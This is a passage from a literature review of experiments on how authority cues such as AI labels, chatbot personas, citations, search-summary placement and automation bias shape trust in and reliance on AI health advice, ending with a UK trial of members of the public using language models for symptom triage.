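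These experiments don't support the idea that labeling a source as a machine makes its medical advice seem more objective. In the studies by Reis and colleagues, the AI label lowered perceived reliability as well as perceived empathy. But Sundar's suggestion that a program seems more objective as it loses its human qualities could still hold for a character bot, because these experiments compared an AI with a clinician, not with the same AI playing a person.

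The penalty for AI is also relative to a clinician. None of these experiments compared AI with a search page, a relative or waiting until morning, which are more likely alternatives late at night. AI's ratings were still fairly good. Landrum's participants rated both AI sources above the midpoint for competence and benevolence, and Sun's gave AI-labelled answers 3.82 out of 5. People may therefore trust AI enough to follow its advice, even if they trust a nurse more.

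### Disclosing AI in an official message

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues tested what happens when a health authority tells readers that it used AI to write a message published under its own name. In December 2024 they showed 1,500 US adults four real social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. The posts covered antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss, and as far as the researchers knew, no AI had been used to make them. One group saw a notice that AI had generated the posts, a second saw a notice that AI had edited them, and a third saw a notice that AI had played no part. The fourth group saw no notice and learned only afterwards that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI without disclosing it.

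An upfront notice lowered the credibility of the posts by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, a small effect given the average rating of 6.12 across the experiment. Labeling posts "edited by AI" was no better than labeling them "generated by AI". Long and colleagues contrast this with a study by Altay and Gilardi (2024), in which the penalty for AI labels disappeared once people read that the AI had done only limited work, such as improving clarity. Without an explanation, most of those participants had assumed that the AI did everything. A label of two or three words may be too short to correct that assumption.

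People who saw an upfront notice also learned less from the posts. The paper describes this as retaining 17% less information, but the 17% seems to be a drop in the odds of answering a question correctly, estimated with a statistical model. Participants overall got 79% of the questions right, and 17% lower odds would reduce that to about 76%. The badge itself doesn't seem to have distracted people, because those who saw a similar badge denying any use of AI learned as much as those who saw no badge.

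Late disclosure did the most damage to the CDC's own reputation. Participants rated the CDC half a point less trustworthy when they learned about the AI afterwards than when the posts disclosed it from the start. The late message mentioned both the use of AI and a decision to hide it, so participants were probably reacting to the concealment as much as to the AI. Hiding the use of AI can keep an organisation's health advice slightly more persuasive until someone finds out.

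### Bots that speak as a colleague or as an institution

A doctor's title is only one kind of persona. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, compared several others with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. These women, known as ASHAs, come from the villages they serve and support mothers and newborns. They have some training but often can't reach a supervisor quickly. The researchers mocked up four WhatsApp chatbots that gave the same information in different voices:

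- a neutral bot with a picture of a robot
- a statistics bot that reported what most ASHAs in the area do
- a friend bot that told stories about a named or nearby ASHA
- a health-department bot with the department's emblem and phrases such as "As per Health Department guidelines"

The workers preferred the friend bot, which won 53 of its 61 comparisons with the others. The health-department bot won 11. One worker said she could ask the friend bot about menstruation or family planning without feeling judged. Another said the department's bot seemed to be checking up on her instead of helping.

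Each worker then read four answers, some correct and some deliberately wrong, and said whether she would follow each one. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper and combine routine and difficult questions.

| Chatbot | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| Statistics | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |
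| Friend | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| Health department | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Workers followed right advice from all four bots at fairly similar rates, but they responded very differently to wrong advice. They accepted almost everything the friend bot said, including 34 of 36 wrong answers. They came close to ideal calibration with the health-department bot, following nine in ten right answers and accepting only 2 of 25 wrong ones. The difference in how often they accepted wrong answers from these two bots is too large to put down to chance. The same pattern appeared on both kinds of question, but splitting the answers this way leaves only about 15 in each group, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

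This result would be unexpected if an official emblem simply made people believe more. In interviews, the workers said the formal style made them slow down and compare the advice with what they knew. "That's how I saw the mistake," one said. Wadhwa and colleagues did not time the responses, so the slowing down is the workers' impression.

Another possible explanation is the wording of the wrong answers. On one question, a pregnant woman wanted to give birth in a medical facility but her family objected. The health-department bot wrongly told the worker that state guidelines advise against insisting. ASHAs learn the official guidance in training, so they could recognise this as false. The friend bot said that a nearby ASHA had stopped counselling a family that resisted. That may well have happened, and an ASHA's training gave her no way to rule it out. Changing the bot's voice therefore also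 changed its claim and how easily a worker could check it.

The benefit of the official voice seems to depend on knowing the official rules. A patient who has never read a cardiology guideline can't check advice labelled "as per cardiology guidelines" against it, so the label might lead them to follow wrong advice more often. The danger of the friendly voice seems more likely to apply to patients too. Several workers treated another ASHA's experience as evidence when they were unsure, and people with a new diagnosis often look for others who have been through the same thing.

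### Advice that sounds like a doctor's

Sometimes the advice itself makes a bot seem like a doctor. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed pairs of chat transcripts to 100 adults on a large campus in Bangalore. Both bots in a pair asked similar questions and reached the same correct diagnosis. One gave treatment advice that followed medical guidelines. The other recommended treatments that are commonly prescribed in India but that guidelines advise against, such as antibiotics for a cold, an antidiarrhoeal drug for a toddler or an injection for a tension headache.

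Overall, 54% of participants preferred the overprescribing bot, which was not significantly different from an even split. But preferences differed clearly by education. Only 28% of participants with no education beyond grade 12 preferred the guideline-based bot, compared with 64% of those with a degree.

Some participants commented that the overprescribing bot sounded more like a doctor, and one mentioned its "big medicine name". Others called it smarter or more empathetic, although the two conversations were nearly identical apart from the treatment. Several saw advice to rest as no treatment at all. The prescription worked as an authority cue for these participants, even though it was the worse advice.

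As in the American results on surprising advice, people favoured advice that matched what they expected from medicine. In the American survey, they expected chest discomfort to require the emergency room, while in Bangalore they often expected antibiotics for a cold. The same preference can therefore make people more cautious in one setting and lead them to take unnecessary drugs in another.

A brief explanation made a large difference. Raghunath and colleagues showed another 100 people the overprescribing bot beside a new one, which gave the guideline-based advice and added a sentence or two about the usual alternative. For the toddler, it said that antidiarrhoeal medicine can work quickly but isn't recommended for children under two. This time 85% preferred the new bot. Some said the explanation showed that the bot was educated, so it may have been one more sign of competence. Others said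 it let them check the reasoning. No version attached an equally polished explanation to the bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations help people choose better advice or make them favour any bot that gives one.

### Uniforms, logos and voices

There is less evidence on visual cues. Boumans and colleagues studied an animated figure that wears a nurse's uniform and answers spoken questions using a Dutch hospital's brochures. They showed two short videos of it to 165 people over 40 in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, and asked them to rate from 0 to 6 how much various features added to their trust. The uniform scored 3.43, the hospital logo 3.52 and the hospital background 4.01. Showing the answer as text on the screen scored highest, at 4.42.

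These scores record what people think influences them. No group saw the figure without its uniform or logo, so the study can't show whether either changed anyone's trust. People may overstate a feature's influence, as with website privacy policies, but a uniform may also influence people who would deny it.

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) compared a human-like AI voice with a machine-like one. They gave 81 people short descriptions of patients and asked them to choose among three diagnoses. Participants then heard a recorded AI recommendation that either agreed with their choice or contradicted it, and chose again. Each person heard the human-like voice, which included breaths and hesitations, for half the cases and the flat, machine-like voice for the rest. The wording of each recommendation was the same in both voices.

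Participants rated the human-like voice as warmer, more pleasant and more trustworthy, but no more competent. This matches the prediction that human-like features raise perceived goodwill more than perceived expertise. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them, and the human-like voice made no detectable difference to that rate. The estimate of the voice's effect on diagnosis changes was imprecise, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The estimates for confidence and response time were more precise and also showed no meaningful difference between the voices.

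Whether the AI agreed with people mattered far more than how it sounded. Agreement raised their confidence by almost a point on a seven-point scale, while contradiction lowered it by only 0.09 on average. The researchers wrote the recommendations to agree or disagree regardless of medical merit, and did not score any diagnosis as correct. So an assistant that agrees with the man's guess about reflux could make him much surer of it without giving him any good reason to be, whatever voice it uses.

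Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found that a cue can raise trust ratings without changing reliance. Most of the other experiments on labels recorded only ratings or stated intentions, and the effects they found may also shrink once people have to make a decision. The Rajasthan study suggests that people can make the best decisions with the bot they like least.

### Characters that claim a licence

None of these experiments used a role-play character that claims to be a licensed doctor, and the closest ones each differ from that case. Shekar's participants had no reason to doubt that a human doctor had written the answers labelled "doctor". Landrum's AI nurse had a medical role but was openly an AI. The friend bot in Rajasthan had a persona and told stories, but it claimed only to be a colleague.

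Users of a character site might see "Dr Ellen" as an AI with a medical theme, or they might half believe that a real doctor is typing. In the first case, she resembles the AI nurse, and her title should add little for most people, except possibly sceptics of medicine. In the second, the results for human labels become relevant. Judging by Landrum's and Sun's figures, believing that a doctor is typing could raise ratings by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and the text would still be the fluent AI prose that readers like. A notice that characters are fictional should matter mainly to this second group.

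The results from Rajasthan also raise the possibility that a persona's personal stories are more dangerous than its title. A character who mentions her own patients, or her own chest pain years ago, offers evidence that users can't check, much as the friend bot did. An experiment could separate these influences by giving the same character a title and a licence number, a title alone, a personal story alone, or none of these. It would need to include wrong answers and ask participants afterwards whether they thought a person was replying.

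## Experiments on citations, links and position in search answers

The main authority cues in a search-integrated answer are its links to sources and its place at the top of the page. The links let users check the answer, which they can't do with a character's stories about her patients. Researchers have studied position for longer, because results pages were mostly lists of links for many years before AI summaries appeared above them.

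### Position before AI summaries

In three experiments with 3,196 people in the US, Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2023), in *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results*, found that people clicked higher results more often but did not trust them more. The researchers shuffled accurate results for questions about Covid-19, and on some pages they put a false result among the top three. Participants chose one result to click and then rated how trustworthy one or more of the results were. They distrusted the false results even near the top. People may click the first link to save effort, rather than because they take a high rank as a sign of quality.

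Rank can still affect decisions without raising trust, because it influences what people read. Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017), in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, studied how people decide when most of the results are wrong. They asked 60 people, mostly university students, whether each of ten medical treatments helps, doesn't help or has inconclusive evidence. The right answers came from Cochrane reviews, which combine the clinical evidence on a treatment. Participants answered for two treatments without search results. For each of the other eight, they saw ten results, of which either two or eight were wrong.

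Participants were right 43% of the time without search results. Mostly correct results raised this to 65%, and mostly incorrect ones lowered it to 23%. The imbalance in the results was realistic, since an earlier audit of a major search engine had found that about 81% of the top ten results for treatment queries described the treatment as helpful.

The order of results seemed to matter less than the mix of correct and incorrect ones. When most results were correct, participants answered correctly 70% of the time if the top result was correct and 59% of the time if the top two were wrong. With only 60 participants, that difference could be due to chance.

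Pogacar and colleagues begin their paper with the case of Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old Chinese student with cancer who found a hospital offering an unapproved experimental treatment through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. His family reportedly spent 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) on the treatment, which didn't help. After he died in 2016, new Chinese rules required search engines to label advertisements clearly. Without a clear label, users may not realise that a result is at the top of the page because someone paid to put it there.

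### One-sided summaries on balanced pages

An AI summary may leave out disagreements between sources that a careful reader could see in a page of links. To find out how often people see such summaries, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 real queries through Google in seven countries in October and November 2024. Google returned an AI answer for 51% of health queries, but for only 1% of queries that mentioned Covid, which the researchers counted separately. This gap suggests that Google was deliberately limiting AI answers about Covid. Google also returned an AI answer for 49% of questions, compared with 16% of statements, so the man's phrasing, "what is it?", made an AI answer more likely. These figures are two years old, and Google has changed the product since.

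Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested how a one-sided summary affects readers. They showed 2,004 US adults a mock search results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Most participants also saw an AI summary of about 100 words that covered only the benefits or only the harms. The favourable summary on raw milk, for example, said it may protect children against asthma and allergies. The summaries added no facts beyond those in the results on the page.

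The summaries still changed people's views. On a six-point scale, a favourable summary raised attitude ratings by 0.38 points compared with no summary, and an unfavourable one lowered them by 0.40. Unfavourable summaries also lowered people's stated intention to consume the product by 0.35 points, while favourable ones raised it by 0.15, which could be due to chance. The summaries had more influence on people who said they knew little about the topic.

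Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes by 0.15 points for favourable summaries and 0.26 points for unfavourable ones, though only the second difference was statistically clear on its own. Position had no detectable effect on intentions or on trust in the summary. These results partly support the prediction that people adopt an answer more readily when it is at the top. Trust ratings did not change with position in the Covid experiments either, so a survey about trust would miss position's influence on what people read and think.

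The participants hadn't asked the question themselves and couldn't click on anything, so the experiment is more like glancing at a page than searching because of a worry. Within those limits, the presence of a summary had a larger effect than its position, so moving AI Overviews down the page would probably remove only part of their influence.

### The AI label and the reference links

Li and Aral also tested how the cues around an AI answer affect trust. They collected Google's AI answers to nine queries and presented the same text in different ways to 4,927 US adults. One group saw it as a plain AI answer. Another saw it as an ordinary search result and was told that AI had not created it. The remaining groups saw the AI answer with one addition, such as reference links. Participants rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers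 averaged the five ratings into a seven-point trust score. The table gives the differences in this score from the plain AI answer.

| Change to the plain AI answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Reference links added | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Uncertain passages highlighted | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Other users' feedback added | +0.02 | +0.02 |
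| Explanation of how AI search works added | −0.01 | +0.01 |

Li and Aral have only weak evidence for their conclusion that people trust AI search less than ordinary search. When they reshuffled participants among the groups by computer, 27% of the shuffles produced a difference in trust at least as large as the real one. The evidence that people are less willing to share AI answers is stronger. The AI penalty was much larger in the experiments that compared AI with doctors or nurses, which fits the idea that the label's effect depends on what AI is compared with.

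Reference links raised trust slightly, and more so among people without a college degree. In some answers, Li and Aral replaced one reference with a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even on the first answer they saw, where participants spent the most time, the researchers found no sign that they noticed a bad reference. But only one link per answer was bad, so participants who clicked only the other links would have found nothing wrong.

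Only two of the nine queries concerned health. One asked whether universal healthcare would be good or bad for Americans' health, and the other asked how often adults need vaccines. References had no significant effect on trust in either answer, though a single query gives much less data than all nine. The vaccine answer was not used in the test of bad references because Google's original answer already misreported its source. It recommended a tetanus booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, while the cited article gave a much wider age range. The finding that bad references raise trust as much as good ones therefore comes from a set of queries with no strictly medical question.

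Highlighting uncertain passages had a larger effect than adding links, while explaining how AI search works had almost no effect. Orange marked statements for which Google had found conflicting content or no content, and green marked supported statements. Using both colours lowered trust by 0.34 points less than using orange alone. Highlighting also reduced trust in the vaccine and healthcare answers.

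The feedback line showed readers what percentage of users had found AI information on the topic helpful. Its average effect was close to zero because half the versions were positive and half negative. Trust was 0.21 points lower for answers with low percentages (5 to 35) than for answers with high ones (65 to 95). The percentages were random, so they changed people's trust without containing any information about the answers.

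### Citations chosen at random

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) replaced all of an answer's citations. On a website they built, 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated its answers for trust from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one or five, shown as small numbers that revealed a web address when hovered over. Some participants saw addresses relevant to the answer, while others saw addresses from earlier participants' questions. Even the relevant pages were not ChatGPT's sources, because the website found them by searching Google for the finished answer.

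Answers without citations received an average trust rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for those with one citation and 8.17 for those with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust. In their statistical model, having citations added 0.39 points and making them random subtracted 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13. That gain is weak evidence by itself that random citations raise trust, especially because the analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people.

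But the 0.27-point penalty for random citations is also hard to explain. Participants could tell a random citation from a relevant one only by moving the mouse over it, which they did in just 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). To lower the average by 0.27, the ratings of those few answers would have had to fall by nearly three points. Yet answers with random citations that someone had checked averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers. Most of the penalty probably reflects chance differences between the groups, in which case random citations raised trust nearly as much as relevant ones.

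People who checked the citations gave lower ratings, so the citation effect also can't have come from them. This supports the prediction that links raise trust even among users who don't open them.

Ding and colleagues think that people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it. They draw on the philosopher Annette Baier, who treated trust as a willingness to stop monitoring someone. But checking might instead lower trust by revealing a poor source. Participants rated each answer only once, after any check, so the ratings don't establish whether the doubt or the check came first. Participants' trust in later answers did not fall after a check, even when the citations were random. This suggests that checking did not damage their trust in the chatbot as a whole, but it is weak evidence about their trust in the answer they had just checked.

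### Whether opening a source helps

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on both questions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* because they recorded decisions as well as ratings. They gave 308 US adults hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI called "Theta" answered half of them wrongly. Its answers came with or without an explanation and with or without three links. The links were real and relevant, and the linked pages were mostly accurate.

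| What Theta's reply contained | Adopted right answers | Adopted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and links | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Explanations led people to adopt more answers, both right and wrong. Links led people to adopt more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When answers included an explanation, as AI health answers usually do, adding links reduced the adoption of wrong answers only from 83% to 77%.

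Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still adopted the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83% when it didn't. A reader needs only arithmetic to spot that contradiction, but a mistake about chest pain is harder for a layperson to see.

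Participants opened at least one link in about 26% of the cases that had links, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. When Theta was right, the figures were 82% and 75%. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be because more careful people clicked more.

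If clicking caused the whole improvement, getting everyone to open a link would lower the adoption of wrong answers only from about 73% to 63%, even though the linked pages were mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so the rates would differ for easier questions, though many health questions are also hard for the people who ask them.

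These results also help with the question that Ding's experiment left open. People who opened a link rated Theta's justification for its answer lower, by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale when Theta was right and by 0.79 when it was wrong. People opened links about equally often in both cases, so they don't seem to have suspected the wrong answers beforehand. The larger drop for wrong answers probably came from what they read. Doubt may lead people to check, but what they find can lower their trust further.

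### Getting people to open health sources

Few experiments have measured clicks on health sources. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, asked 57 people to use a simulated chatbot to learn about coffee and heart health. The chatbot gave three replies, each with two links, and one reply contained an error that the linked pages could correct. About half the participants saw a friendly version with emojis and jokes, and the rest saw a scientific one with statistics and technical terms. Everyone then answered three true-or-false questions, with a small bonus for each right answer.

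Two-thirds of the participants (38 of 57) opened no link. The friendly version led to more visits to source pages but not to more separate links opened, so people could have been returning to the same pages. Four participants made more than 20 visits each, compared with an average of 3.6, and with so few people in the study, the difference in visits may depend heavily on those four. The two versions did not differ reliably in how often people agreed with the chatbot, how many questions they got right or how much they trusted it, but only a large difference would have shown up in a group this small.

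Degachi and colleagues also found signs that health literacy (the ability to find, understand and use health information) affected how participants responded to each version. Those with low health literacy opened more links in the scientific version, perhaps because they found it harder to follow. If so, making an answer easier to read might reduce checking among the people who most need to check. Splitting 57 participants by both health literacy and version leaves only about ten in each group, so this is at most an idea to test in a larger study.

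Participants' comments give a simpler reason for the low number of clicks. One person uses chatbots "to get information in one place" and would go to Google to visit other pages. Another was satisfied partly because the chatbot had supplied links, but hadn't used them to check anything.

A researcher's presence seems to increase checking. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and the source-clicking rate was 64%, compared with 26% in the online experiment. Providing more links may also increase checking. In Ding's experiment, 58% of people who saw five citations checked at least one during the session, compared with 25% of those who saw one, though a mouse is also more likely to pass over one of five numbers by accident. None of these participants had symptoms of their own, and a frightened person might open more links or stop at the first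 reassuring sentence.

### A citation that nobody opens

An unopened citation is useful evidence only if the product's links usually support its sentences, or if the product adds links to good answers more often than to bad ones. A user can't tell whether either is true from a single answer.

Unopened links don't always lead people to follow more wrong answers. In Kim's main experiment, people who had links but opened none adopted wrong answers 76% of the time, compared with 81% when there were no links. Seeing the full web addresses may have helped, and the comparison isn't randomised. But when Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's average confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, even though 68% of them had adopted the wrong answer.

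If a reader checks a reference on an ordinary web page and reports an error, the page can be corrected for every later visitor, including those who never open references. This works less well for AI answers, which can change with the wording of a query. Google withdrew its summaries for two queries about liver tests after journalists checked them, but a person who finds a bad link under an unusual question may be the only one who sees that answer.

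A valid link can mislead people too. Suppose the man with the tight chest reads that discomfort after meals is often reflux, with a hospital's name beside the sentence. The hospital's page may say that and then list the signs of a heart problem, including tightness when climbing stairs. The citation is accurate, and the hospital's name makes the reassurance more convincing, but the summary left out the warning, so he has to open the page to see it.

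## Experiments on whether people act on the advice

Automation researchers describe two kinds of error that result from automation bias. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it. The man would make one if he read only the summary, which leaves out the warning about stairs, and never thought of the stairs himself. A commission error is following the machine despite evidence against it. He would make one if he took an antacid because an assistant suggested reflux, even though he had felt the same tightness on the stairs that morning.

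Experiments on automation bias record what people do with advice, whereas most of the experiments on names and voices recorded what people thought of it. The classic automation bias experiments come from aviation.

### Students and pilots

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. In a simple flight simulation, eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and several gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

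Skitka reports in *Automation*, a report for NASA, that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students who had only the instruments missed 0.18 of them (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on the same screen.

These students estimated, on average, that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, below the actual 94%. Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility for the tasks tended to make more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. Asking users about responsibility might therefore reveal more about their reliance on an aid than asking about its accuracy.

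Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco with a false engine-fire message. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, so a survey alone would have made them look more careful than they were.

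Skitka gave Aviation Today several possible reasons for such behaviour. People may treat computers as authority figures smarter than themselves, but they also like to save effort and share responsibility. If saving effort is the main reason, removing authority cues from a product would prevent only some of the errors.

The aid still helped overall. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. Skitka's averages imply that the aid raised accuracy from 82% to 94% on the 88 events it handled correctly, and lowered accuracy from 99% to 47% on the other 12. At those rates, it would have had no overall benefit if it had failed on about 20% of events instead of 12%. A health assistant could likewise improve decisions on average while seriously harming the people who get its wrong answers.

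Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this kind of research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that people become complacent about automation when several tasks compete for their attention. Complacency affects both novices and experts, and simple practice does not overcome it.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Hospitals have long used software that suggests diagnoses or warns about prescriptions. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies with a focus on healthcare and found that wrong advice from such software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This increase is relative, so clinicians who would make 20 errors in 100 cases without the software would make about 25 with its wrong advice. Goddard and colleagues list several factors that may affect automation bias, including where the advice appears on the screen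 and whether the system displays its confidence, which are both authority cues.

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* cites another finding from the same review, that clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions in favour of wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases. The article also describes a real mix-up between Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, and diltiazem, a heart drug. A nurse noticed that the drug cabinet's screen did not match the patient's record, but trusted the screen because the record entry was handwritten.

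Clinicians have made similar errors with heart tracings. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of automated readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The clinicians corrected most of the errors, but they were trained to read the tracings themselves.

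*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which expertise only partly protected radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced.

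These losses are far larger than 6% to 11%, partly because the measures differ. The 6% to 11% counts only clinicians who gave up a right answer they had already reached. The radiologists' figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. A patient who asks an assistant before forming any opinion is more like the radiologists in this respect.

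Doctors also follow wrong advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

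Physicians who received some erroneous AI recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their top-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. Only half of the recommendations they received contained errors, so the drop in scores on those cases may have been about twice the overall gap.

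The preregistered plan for the trial in *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025) treats a larger gap between the groups as a sign of stronger automation bias. But some of the gap must come from the correct advice the control group received on the same three cases. The trial had no group that worked unaided, so it can't show how much worse wrong advice is than no advice. Every physician had also taken the course, so the trial shows that training did not prevent these errors, but it can't show whether training reduced them.

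*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a classroom exercise with second-year medical students, whose expertise is closer to that of patients. The students heard a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI and then worked on a diagnosis with a chatbot. They did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence, yet the weakest students gained the most. People who know little medicine may likewise have the most to gain from an assistant and be the least able to catch its mistakes.

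Clinicians can also fail to use good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians with conventional resources. An August 2026 article in Medical Economics discusses algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when its advice is good, which is strongest among trained experts.

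### A trial with the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between a model's performance and its users' performance in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an experiment with 1,298 UK adults. Participants read scenarios about a patient with symptoms at home, and had to choose a level of care and name the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a sensible person might consider.

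The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

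| Who named a condition, and when | Named at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model, during a conversation with a user | 69% |
| User, in the final answer | under 34.5% |
| Control group, in the final answer | about 45% |

The second figure averages the three models' results, and the last is estimated from the paper's report that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. People with an AI model were therefore worse at naming relevant conditions than people without one. They were also less likely to name the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

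The models were less accurate at choosing the level of care. Alone, they chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, ranging from 48.8% for Llama 3 to 64.7% for GPT-4o. People using them chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

Participants who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had made no better decisions. However, participants were more confident in their choice of care when it was right than when it was wrong.

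### Where the conversations failed

In the table, accuracy fell by about 26 points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the user's final answer. Some users probably named a relevant condition from their own knowledge, so even more of the models' correct suggestions may have gone unused.

To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user added symptoms later. One person given a gallstones scenario did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could answer.

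Omitting one word may greatly change the advice a user gets. Two users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario were signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o correctly told the user who said the headache came on suddenly to seek emergency care, but told the other, who left that out, to lie down in a dark room. The model failed as well as the user, because a doctor who heard those symptoms would have asked how the headache began.

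The models also made mistakes that users didn't cause. In two conversations, a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the user provided more detail. One model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Users sometimes corrected the model, as in a kidney-stone scenario where Llama 3 misread the symptoms and the user steered it back to a correct conclusion.

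The second loss seems to occur because users have trouble choosing among suggestions. On average, the models mentioned 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Users' final answers contained 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list. If users had been good at picking the right suggestions, the second percentage would have been much higher than the first. This is also poor resolution, but within a single answer, and it would not show up in an average rating of the assistant.

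All three models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether their users would do better. Newer models could plausibly reduce the first loss by asking about missing symptoms. Reducing the second depends more on how an assistant presents its conclusion. It could, for example, commit to the most urgent possibility instead of listing three.

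Tests without real people did not reliably predict how well people would do with a model's help. When the researchers replaced participants with a language model playing the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, well above the figure for human participants, and it did well on different scenarios than they did. Models' scores on medical exam questions were also a poor guide to how their users would do. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a topic while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

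### Deference and failed communication

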